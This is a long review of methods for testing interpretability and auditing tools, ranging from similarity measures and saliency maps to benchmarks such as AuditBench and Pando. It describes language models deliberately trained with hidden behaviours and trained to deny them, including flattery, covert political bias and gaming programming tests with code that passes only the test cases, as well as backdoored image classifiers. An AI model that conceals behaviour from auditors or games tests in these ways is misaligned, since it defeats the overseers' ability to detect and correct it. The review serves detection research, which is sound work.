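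Grounding by design doesn't rely on outputs in principle, but *ReSi* still used accuracy to check its groups, so it can't confirm a difference that leaves behaviour unchanged. The transformations that Braun and colleagues used suggest a stricter version. A tester could add unused neurons to a network, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, which changes no output in networks with the common ReLU activation. The tester could then see which harmless changes a measure reacts to. This would test specificity better than the seed trial, which had to assume that the change was harmless.

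The safest reply to the objections above is to claim only that Procrustes distances partly track HANS accuracy in those 100 models. The correlation of 0.55 shows this whatever one thinks about internal similarity. The objections defeat only the stronger claim that Procrustes gives the true distance between two networks, which the correlation doesn't establish and which someone who wants to detect behavioural differences doesn't need.

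### Measuring the functional difference directly

If behaviour is what matters, it may be simpler to do without the similarity measure. *Transferred Discrepancy* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining the difference between two representations by the predictions they support on downstream tasks. For each task, a tester trains one output layer on each representation and averages the difference between the two layers' predictions over the inputs. With several tasks, the score is the largest of these averages. Because the score compares predictions, not accuracies, it also distinguishes models that make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that, by this standard, networks trained from different seeds had learned slightly different features.

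Ding and colleagues' objection was that a few probing tasks may miss differences that nobody thought to test. The obvious remedy is to use more tasks, but this has its own problem. Feng and colleagues worked out what happens with linear readouts and a set containing every task that weighted sums of the two representations can express, suitably normalised. With plenty of data and equally wide layers, the score approaches the largest value of

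2(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)²

over all the canonical correlations ρ between the representations. If two layers of 768 neurons share every direction except one, that direction has ρ = 0 and the score is at least 2, as it would be for two unrelated layers. Averaging over random tasks instead of taking the maximum gives about 0.003, and Feng and colleagues proved that this average is equivalent to a version of CCA. The tester still has to decide which differences matter, but now does so by choosing tasks instead of a formula. With a very broad set of tasks, the direct method also inherits CCA's habit of counting directions that may hold only noise.

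The objection applies to Ding and colleagues' own suite too. They validated the measures on a handful of behaviours, so it is an extrapolation to hope that a measure will reveal untested ones. The HANS benchmark gives that hope some support, because the distances came from ordinary sentences, but the challenge set gives much less.

A compromise is to compare only the part of a representation that a task needs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) takes two classes, such as cars and planes, and finds the direction in each representation that best separates them. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly it resembles one class or the other. The score is the correlation between the two representations' sets of positions, computed separately within each class so that they don't look similar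 merely because both separate cars from planes.

A test of the method compared recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys with each other and with 43 image classifiers. The similarity score was about 0.57 between the monkeys and 0.29 on average between a classifier and a monkey. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The method ignores the unused neurons and irrelevant features that distort general measures, and it detects finer differences than a comparison of labels does. But it assumes that the network or brain uses the best linear readout, and it can't find a difference on a task that the tester didn't choose.

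### What a tool has to add

A similarity measure is worth using only if it provides information that the models' outputs don't. The simplest baseline is how much two models' predictions differ on the same ordinary inputs. For the 100 BERTs, that disagreement might predict the gap in HANS accuracy. If it did so as well as Procrustes does, there would be no reason to look at the activations. A suite should therefore report what a measure adds after controlling for output disagreement, preferably on behaviours that weren't used to choose the measure.

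A measure could also help locate the layer where two models diverge. Comparing their outputs can show that they diverge, but not where. To test this, one must know the right layer in advance. For example, a tester could change only the weights after a certain point in a network and check that the distances stay at zero up to that point.

The best evidence that representations contain something beyond current behaviour comes from what models do after further training. In Yang and Park's experiment, copying a good model's activations helped other models generalise better after fine-tuning, while copying its outputs on ordinary text did not. If a measure could identify models that will generalise well before they are fine-tuned, researchers would not need to fine-tune every candidate, and they could easily check its predictions afterwards.

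## Can the same test be applied to saliency maps and feature visualisations?

Unlike a similarity measure, a saliency map or feature visualisation is an image that describes a single model. Applying the same test to these tools therefore requires a way to decide whether one model's images are unusual. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared each model's images with those the same tool produces for a group of ordinary models.

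### Ordinary and anomalous models

The ordinary models are 12 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differ only in seed. Another 24 ResNet-50s, in seven families, have known peculiarities. Three of the families, with ten models in total, have what Denain and Steinhardt call stark anomalies, which generally lower accuracy even on ordinary test images. Of these ten models, three were trained on noisy images, six on images altered slightly to fool the network (adversarial training), and one on pictures repainted in other styles, which makes it rely more on shape and less on texture.

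The other four families have subtle anomalies, which mainly affect unusual images:

- Six models have a backdoor, in which a trigger pattern in the image leads to a preset answer. Their accuracy on ordinary images falls by at most one percentage point.
- Four models have a spurious feature. They learned from images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of them.
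- Three models never saw any images from one class: backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels.
- One model learned from images with blurred faces. It does much worse on harmonicas, because the blur hides them.

Four of the five tools produce saliency maps. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the class score along the way. Guided Backpropagation traces the class score back to the pixels and discards negative contributions at each step. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, using the activations of the last convolutional layer weighted by their effect on the class score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the last two maps. The fifth, Caricatures, is a feature visualisation that generates a new picture to activate a layer in the same pattern as the original image, but more strongly.

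### The anomaly score

Let z be a tool's visualisation of one input for the model under test, and z₁ to zₙ its visualisations of the same input for the n ordinary models. The anomaly score is

A = (average of d(z, zᵢ) over all i) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

A score near 1 means that the model's visualisation is about as far from the ordinary ones as those are from each other. The distance d is LPIPS, which agrees fairly well with human judgements of how alike two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and compares the activations, so this test depends on a distance between representations, as the tests of similarity measures did.

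Suppose there are three ordinary models, and the distances between their visualisations are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, with an average of 0.12.

| Model | Distances to the ordinary models | Average | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.10, 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.12, 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Suspect X | 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
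| Suspect Y | 0.12, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.127 | 1.06 |

A tool detects a model if the model's average score over 50 ordinary test images is higher than that of every ordinary model. Here the tool detects X but not Y.

The example leaves out each ordinary model's zero distance to itself, but the formula, read literally, includes it. Including it would lower the ordinary scores by a third here and by a twelfth with 12 models, so some harmless models would look anomalous. Even with the zeros left out, a thirteenth ordinary model would have the highest score about one time in 13. A tool that gave random scores would therefore detect about two of the 24 anomalous models on average.

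### Which models the tools detected

The table converts the published detection rates into numbers of models.

| Anomaly | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Repainted images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
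| Spurious feature | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only stark anomaly that any of the tools missed was the mildest case of adversarial training. But stark anomalies show up as low accuracy, so a user wouldn't need a visualisation to notice that something was wrong.

On the subtle anomalies, the results depend on the tool. Caricatures detected every backdoored model but only a quarter of the models with a spurious feature. Integrated Gradients detected only 17% of the backdoored models but all of those with a spurious feature. Averaging the caricature score over seven layers helped, since no single layer detected all six backdoors.

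Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with two other networks inside LPIPS and described the results as similar. The overall pattern holds, but individual results change a good deal. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with the original network, one with the second and five with the third. With each alternative, it also detected one of the three models with a missing class. A result of "none detected" therefore depends on both the tool and the distance used.

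### Recognising the affected images

Localisation means identifying the inputs on which a model is unusual, while detection means identifying only whether it is unusual. For each subtle anomaly, Denain and Steinhardt took 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the model was expected to behave strangely, such as images with the backdoor trigger or images from the missing class. A good tool should give the second group higher anomaly scores.

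They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two affected images score 1.4 and 1.1 and two ordinary ones score 1.2 and 1.0, the affected image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Only 31% of the AUROC values exceeded 0.7, and 54% lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a range the paper treats as indistinguishable from chance. For 40 images of each kind, the usual formula gives a slightly wider chance range, from about 0.37 to 0.63.

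These percentages make saliency maps look worse than they were, because they count each of the seven Caricature layers as a separate tool. Of the 56 values for saliency maps, 36 exceeded 0.7, compared with 13 of the 98 for Caricatures. Two-thirds of those 36 came from backdoors, where all four tools scored at least 0.94.

Even that success is less impressive because a tester could find the same images by comparing the models' predictions. Each saliency map explains the class that its model predicts. On an image with the trigger, the backdoored model predicts its preset class while the ordinary models usually predict the real one, so the maps explain different predictions.

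The two tests can give opposite results for the same tool. Integrated Gradients detected only one backdoored model but localised the trigger images for all six. Caricatures detected all six but picked out the trigger images reasonably well only at the deepest of the seven layers. The results differ partly because the 50 images in the detection test contain no triggers, so a tool has to find traces of the backdoor in how the model processes ordinary pictures.

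Integrated Gradients had localisation AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for the models trained with class numbers in 10%, 30% or 50% of the images, but only 0.42 for the model trained with numbers in every image. This result puzzled Denain and Steinhardt. A likely reason is that the last model was never trained on an image without a number, so the supposedly ordinary images, which have none, are also unlike its training data.

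### Why a failure means more than a pass

Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. The ordinary models differ only in seed, so they vary little and anomalies are easier to detect. Real models also differ in architecture and training settings. Half of the backdoored models had the trigger in 30% to 50% of their training images, far more than a stealthy attacker would use. In the localisation test, the tool only has to recognise affected images that someone has already collected, but a real auditor would first have to think of them. A tool that fails these tests is therefore probably not sensitive enough, and even a tool that passes may fail in practice.

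This argument is stronger for localisation than for detection. The detection test used 50 random images, and with 1,000 classes, a given missing class has only about a 5% chance of appearing among them. The model may therefore process all 50 images almost normally, and Denain and Steinhardt suggest that losing one class hardly changes the features a network learns. But the localisation test did run the tools on images from the missing class, and only two of the 33 AUROC values for those models exceeded 0.7.

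Both tests require a group of ordinary models. Training a dozen ResNet-50s is affordable, but few developers could train a dozen copies of a large new model just to check a tool. Older models would be a poor reference because a new model would differ from them in many harmless ways. Denain and Steinhardt suggest replacing the ordinary models with a specification of what a model should do, and looking for departures from it.

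### Random weights and edge detectors

In an earlier test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The same two tools failed a second test, in which the comparison network had memorised shuffled labels.

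Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked like the original image after much of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the original signs. A person looking at the maps could easily miss this change.

Surprisingly, Guided Backpropagation detected 15 of the 24 anomalous models and Grad-CAM only 13. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that Guided Backpropagation and related methods ignore the weights of a network's higher layers. They could still respond to anomalies that change the lower layers, as noisy images and adversarial training probably do, which may help explain the result.

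*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the *Sanity Checks* test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. So failing the original test is weaker evidence against a tool than it first seemed.

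### When the user doesn't know the flaw

The 2020 tests also covered more realistic faults. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest, and it learned to classify the backgrounds. Every saliency method they tried put weight on the background. But the methods could not identify mislabelled training images, because the map for an image looked much the same whether the model had learned the right or wrong label.

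They then asked 54 people to judge whether a classifier was ready to sell. The participants could see both the saliency maps and the model's predictions, and relied mostly on the predictions. When the model relied on the background, most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended it.

The researchers in that experiment knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies users who don't know the flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues first sorted models by their behaviour. A model counted as spurious if adding a cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, moved more than 85% of suitable images into the cue's class, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%. They then compared the two kinds of model on images without the cue, which are all that an unsuspecting user would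 have. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two kinds. In a study with 200 people, none of the methods helped those who had not heard about the cue.

This comparison also depends on how one measures the distance between two maps. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of similarity score to two artificial explainers, one that always marked the right region and one that produced only noise. The similarity between spurious and normal models was 0.991 for the perfect explainer and 0.996 for the noise, so the score barely separated the two explainers.

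Cardozo and colleagues replaced the fixed distance with a classifier. For each type of cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple drawings of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could sort explanations from the remaining 30 of each. With saliency maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contain information about the flaw that, as the user study shows, people often can't see. But the classifier was trained on examples of that flaw, and a user looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples.

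### Finding a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50. The triggers were small patches (such as a smiley face), visual styles, and everyday objects (such as a fork). For the patches, they tested 16 saliency methods by correlating each map with the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better on average.

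This is compatible with the near-perfect localisation of backdoors by Denain and Steinhardt, because localisation in their test means identifying which images are affected, whereas here it means identifying which pixels are responsible. An edge detector can partly outline a patch without using the network, since the patch has sharp edges, but it would automatically fail the anomaly test because it gives the same picture for every model.

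Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that generate images likely to set off the backdoor, so the user needs no examples of the trigger. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to choose the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best tools, people were right less than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no tool revealed the style triggers well. Visualising single inner neurons was less useful than visualising the output neuron for the backdoor's target class. The design needs only one trained model and measures whether people can use the tool. However, it used 12 triggers and multiple-choice answers, so the results may depend on the details of the survey. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real flaws are probably harder to find.

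### What has changed since

Saliency maps are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends them for triage, debugging and first audits, but not as the only evidence of how a model works. Newer tests are better at separating what a model learned from what its input looks like.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained three groups of classifiers to tell cats from dogs. In the first group's training images, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second group's, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in the third group's, it didn't appear at all. The first group came to rely on the watermark. The group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

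All five saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups, including the models that had never seen one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A user who saw a highlighted watermark would conclude that the model relied on it, which would be wrong for two of the three groups. The experiment may slightly underestimate the methods because Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the values and averaged over the whole area. In the sanity checks, it was the signs that changed for Integrated Gradients.

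Some tools now describe a flaw in words. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that generates and edits images, watches how a classifier's score changes, and writes down what the classifier seems to depend on. They tested it on 130 models with 18 types of planted dependence, such as recognising a bird more readily on a beach. The score is the share of new images for which the description correctly predicts a high or low response, so the test doesn't need ordinary models or a measure of distance between pictures. When a model required two attributes together, the agent found both 80% of the time, while an older agent that didn't check its own conclusions never did. When either attribute was enough, the newer agent found both only 20% of the time.

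However, Li and colleagues created these flaws with a rule instead of training them into networks. Each model combines an object detector with a separate attribute detector, and the rule lowers the score when the attribute is missing. This makes the true answer certain and new models easy to make. The benchmark can test tools that use a model's outputs, but it can't show whether a tool that reads activations would find a flaw the network had learned.

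Researchers have also applied the random-weights check to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that common quality scores for these features were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. A simple measure of the range of words each feature responded to did separate them. Features in later layers responded to a wider range in trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few words in random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and the score for changing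 the model's behaviour through the features didn't fall.

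## Can it be applied to tools for auditing language models?

A tester who trains a behaviour into a language model knows what an auditing tool should help find, and can score the tool by whether it helps someone name that behaviour. Researchers call the trained model a model organism. The scoring is more direct than in the earlier tests because the answer is a sentence, such as "the model flatters its user", and a judge only has to decide whether it describes the behaviour the tester trained in.

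Black-box auditing tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change its activations, and four of them recur in the tests:

- A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, which carry labels such as "AI regulation".
- The logit lens translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model would predict if that layer were the last.
- An activation oracle is a second language model that takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them.
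- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, to see how its answers change.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one version of the model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

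One set of models learned its behaviours from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate them, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Another set learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. All the models then had weaker or stronger further training that made them less likely to admit the behaviour. There are 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two kinds of data and two strengths of further training.

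The investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any matches the planted behaviour. There are 16 runs for each pairing of model and configuration, which makes 11,648 investigations in total.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success over all 56 models |
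|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside any chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes a varied batch of prompts, runs them and gives the investigator the results. The techniques made a difference only in these versions, where the investigator didn't have to write and run the prompts itself.

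The test is lenient because an investigator gets full credit if any one of its ten guesses is correct. An investigator that always listed common faults, such as flattery, would sometimes succeed without having learned anything about the model. Running the same investigator on the original Llama model would show how often that happens.

The lead of the best tool, scaffolded text completion, depends on how the models learned their behaviour. It succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models with weaker training against admitting the behaviour, and in 83% on those with stronger training. Its overall score was 58.0% across four groups of 14 models, which implies an average of only about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. Document-trained models learned from text that describes the behaviour, so asking them to continue raw text probably makes them reproduce those descriptions.

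White-box tools raised the success rate in only one group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against admissions. The rate in that group rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with a white-box tool. It stayed at about 34% for the conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, and fell by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the two groups with the stronger training.

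These averages cover five white-box tools, one of which, steering towards honesty, lowered scores everywhere. In the group where white-box tools helped, steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Over all 56 models, the published figures imply that those four scored roughly 3 points above chat alone. They are therefore somewhat better than the five-tool average suggests, though still far behind the best black-box tool.

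The gain was also measured on only 14 models. The investigator recognised one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. This behaviour alone adds almost 6 points to the oracle's average for the group. It is also one of the six behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools. They developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against admissions, so part of the advantage in those groups may come from tuning. Tuning can't explain why the conversation-trained models showed no gain, because half of the 12 were trained on conversations.

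### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A tool can produce the right evidence and still not help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They ran each tool on the models without an investigator and asked a judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this static test often failed to improve the investigator's results.

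One reason is that the investigator hardly used some of the tools. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours of document-trained models, but with the plain version the investigator succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these up. Petri's summaries mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. When the investigator read these summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs its questions were about ideas taken from Petri.

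In some runs the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

An AuditBench score measures how well a particular investigator does with a tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less scaffolding. The static test has the opposite weakness, because it credits a tool for a clue that only someone who already knew the answer would notice.

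### When the model explains itself

An investigator with a white-box tool can still chat with the model, and may learn the behaviour from its replies. If a benchmark doesn't account for this, the tool can get credit for information that was available without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a test that controls for it.

The test uses 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that uses one to four of the ten facts in each input. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and then predicted its decisions on 90 other inputs. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, so no judge has to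 decide whether a description is close enough to the real rule.

When the model's explanations were true, no white-box tool beat asking the model. When they were false or missing, tools that use gradients to trace a decision back to the input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores reflected which facts determined the decision, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which facts the input contained. Saliency maps showed a similar fault, highlighting a watermark whether or not the classifier relied on it.

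Another approach is to train the model to report its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version describe what it learned. The same adapter should also make a new model describe its behaviour.

In one comparison on AuditBench, an investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead is less certain than it looks, because the best black-box tool reaches 58.0% in the current version of AuditBench.

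The adapter's results also depend on the fine-tuning settings. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested it on seven hidden behaviours under several settings, and its success ranged from near-perfect to zero. Where it failed, it reported a made-up behaviour over 95% of the time, and an auditor could not tell these reports from correct ones without checking them. *WaXup* (2026), a refinement of the training method, raised the rate of correct self-reports by only 0.36 percentage points on document-trained models with the stronger training against admitting their behaviour.

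### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

White-box tools may have done better on the document-trained models because of how those models learned the behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 random texts. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the texts.

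The average difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers, and its average difference, translated into words, gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations usually made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI investigator and graded its descriptions from 1 to 5. The investigator reached grade 2 or higher on 91% of 33 model organisms while asking the models at most five questions. Without the results, it did so on only 39%, even with 50 questions. Grade 2 is fairly easy to reach, since recognising the general subject is often enough. Grade 4 requires much more detail, and the investigator reached it on 30% of the organisms with the results and 1% without them.

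The traces look like a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced this constant part of the activations with the original model's values, error on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and error on ordinary text fell in two of them. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, but sometimes also weakened the planted belief. Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces.

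A tool can succeed on a model organism by detecting its narrow training, which would not help with a behaviour that arose during ordinary training. This could explain part of the AuditBench pattern, because half of the training conversations there were ordinary, while all of the documents described the planted behaviour.

Two models can also be compared from their outputs alone, and a simple baseline does well at this. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods, using two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers and summarises the ones that recur. The more elaborate method feeds the answers to a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are more active on one model's text.

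They scored every proposed difference on 500 new prompts:

frequency = (prompts on which the difference appears) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts on which it appears in the predicted direction) / (prompts on which it appears)

A single combined score would hide the distinction between a rare but reliable difference and a common but unreliable one. Suppose one difference appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted direction, while another appears on every prompt but in the predicted direction only 55% of the time. Subtracting the percentage of prompts where the difference goes against the prediction from the percentage where it matches gives both a score of 10%.

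The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, but the simple one gave more general descriptions. Both identified a model trained to give risky financial advice. The model's tendency to give harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of prompts, but always in the right model.

Both failed to detect that one model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Instead, they reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts, so no method that relied on those answers could have found it.

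Frequency and accuracy can't reveal such a miss, because they are measured only on the differences a method proposes. The planted behaviour exposed the miss, but a benchmark that accepts only planted behaviour gives no credit for finding true side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in AuditBench, where an investigator may report a real fault that the original Llama model already had.

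### The same behaviour from different training

AuditBench varies the training recipe but doesn't ensure that a behaviour is equally strong under each one, and a model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to audit with any tool. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of the behaviour's strength. It keeps the behaviour nearly constant and tests whether a tool's success depends on the recipe, whereas the seed-and-depth suites test whether a tool's output follows differences in behaviour.

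Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in two small language models: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven methods for each behaviour in each model. Three methods train the model on demonstrations, documents, and pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), respectively. Three more use the same data mixed with an equal amount of unrelated material. The seventh adds the behaviour to the data for the original model's preference training, which should be closer to how an unwanted behaviour would really arise. The full set of 61 models also includes repeats with reordered or differently produced training data.

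To make each behaviour about equally strong across models, they measured how often each model showed it on prompts that should trigger it, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data. On new prompts, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at a rate within 6 percentage points of the model trained by the seventh method. The behaviours almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. An AI investigator that saw only ordinary output could rarely identify the behaviours, except in the document-trained submarine models based on OLMo, one of the two base models. The main results exclude all the document-trained submarine models.

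Scores still varied widely for activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement called the Jacobian lens. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to read rarely held for another behaviour, tool or base model. The most consistent result was that models trained with the seventh method were among the hardest for activation oracles and steering.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, made the behaviours even harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher. When the behaviour was equally strong in both groups, activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in the models that had learned it directly.

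| Type of teacher | Oracle success on its students |
|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Preference training | 5.6% |

This may be because fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the model. A student model is trained only on its teacher's answers, which show the behaviour in the teacher's usual writing style.

The results on mixed data are less consistent than those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit-lens results lean towards Minder and colleagues' finding, but many were too close to the noise level to count. Testers therefore can't assume that a behaviour is harder to identify in a model trained on mixed data.

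Reordering the training data had little effect, but changing the seed could produce large distances under some similarity measures. Two reordered copies of each baking model scored almost the same as the original, which suggests that the differences between recipes aren't due to chance in a single run. However, the tools did poorly on the baking models, and low scores leave little room for variation. Repeating the test with the Italian food models would be more informative.

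The variation in a tool's scores across training recipes may not all count against it, since models that behave alike may still differ internally. But an auditor wants to know the behaviour, which is the same in every version. A high score on models trained with one recipe is therefore weak evidence that the tool will work on models trained with another. A benchmark suite should include several recipes for each behaviour, match the resulting models on how strongly they show it, and report that strength.

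A tester also has to check how strong the trained behaviour is in each model used. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass a test fixed in advance, so a tool that found nothing in the other six might have been correct.

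### What makes a fair test model?

Two models can match on one behaviour without being equally suitable for a test. Two of the Lottery's baking models show their false beliefs at a rate of 71%, but one repeats itself in ordinary conversation. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a model organism.

| Criterion | What to check |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | It appears on prompts with the trigger, and rarely on matching prompts without it |
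| Abilities survive | Scores on tests of knowledge and conversation stay close to the original model's |
| Output is natural | A judge can't tell the model's written reasoning from the original's, and differences in activations don't reveal the planted subject |

In these checks on 80 models from *Pando*, conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and the naturalness of the written reasoning had fallen to 47%. Retraining the models with preference pairs recovered much of the loss.

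The damage can distort a comparison between tools. One *Pando* model had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and it wrote nothing when asked for an explanation. This makes questioning look less useful than it would be with a normal model, which gives white-box tools an unfair advantage.

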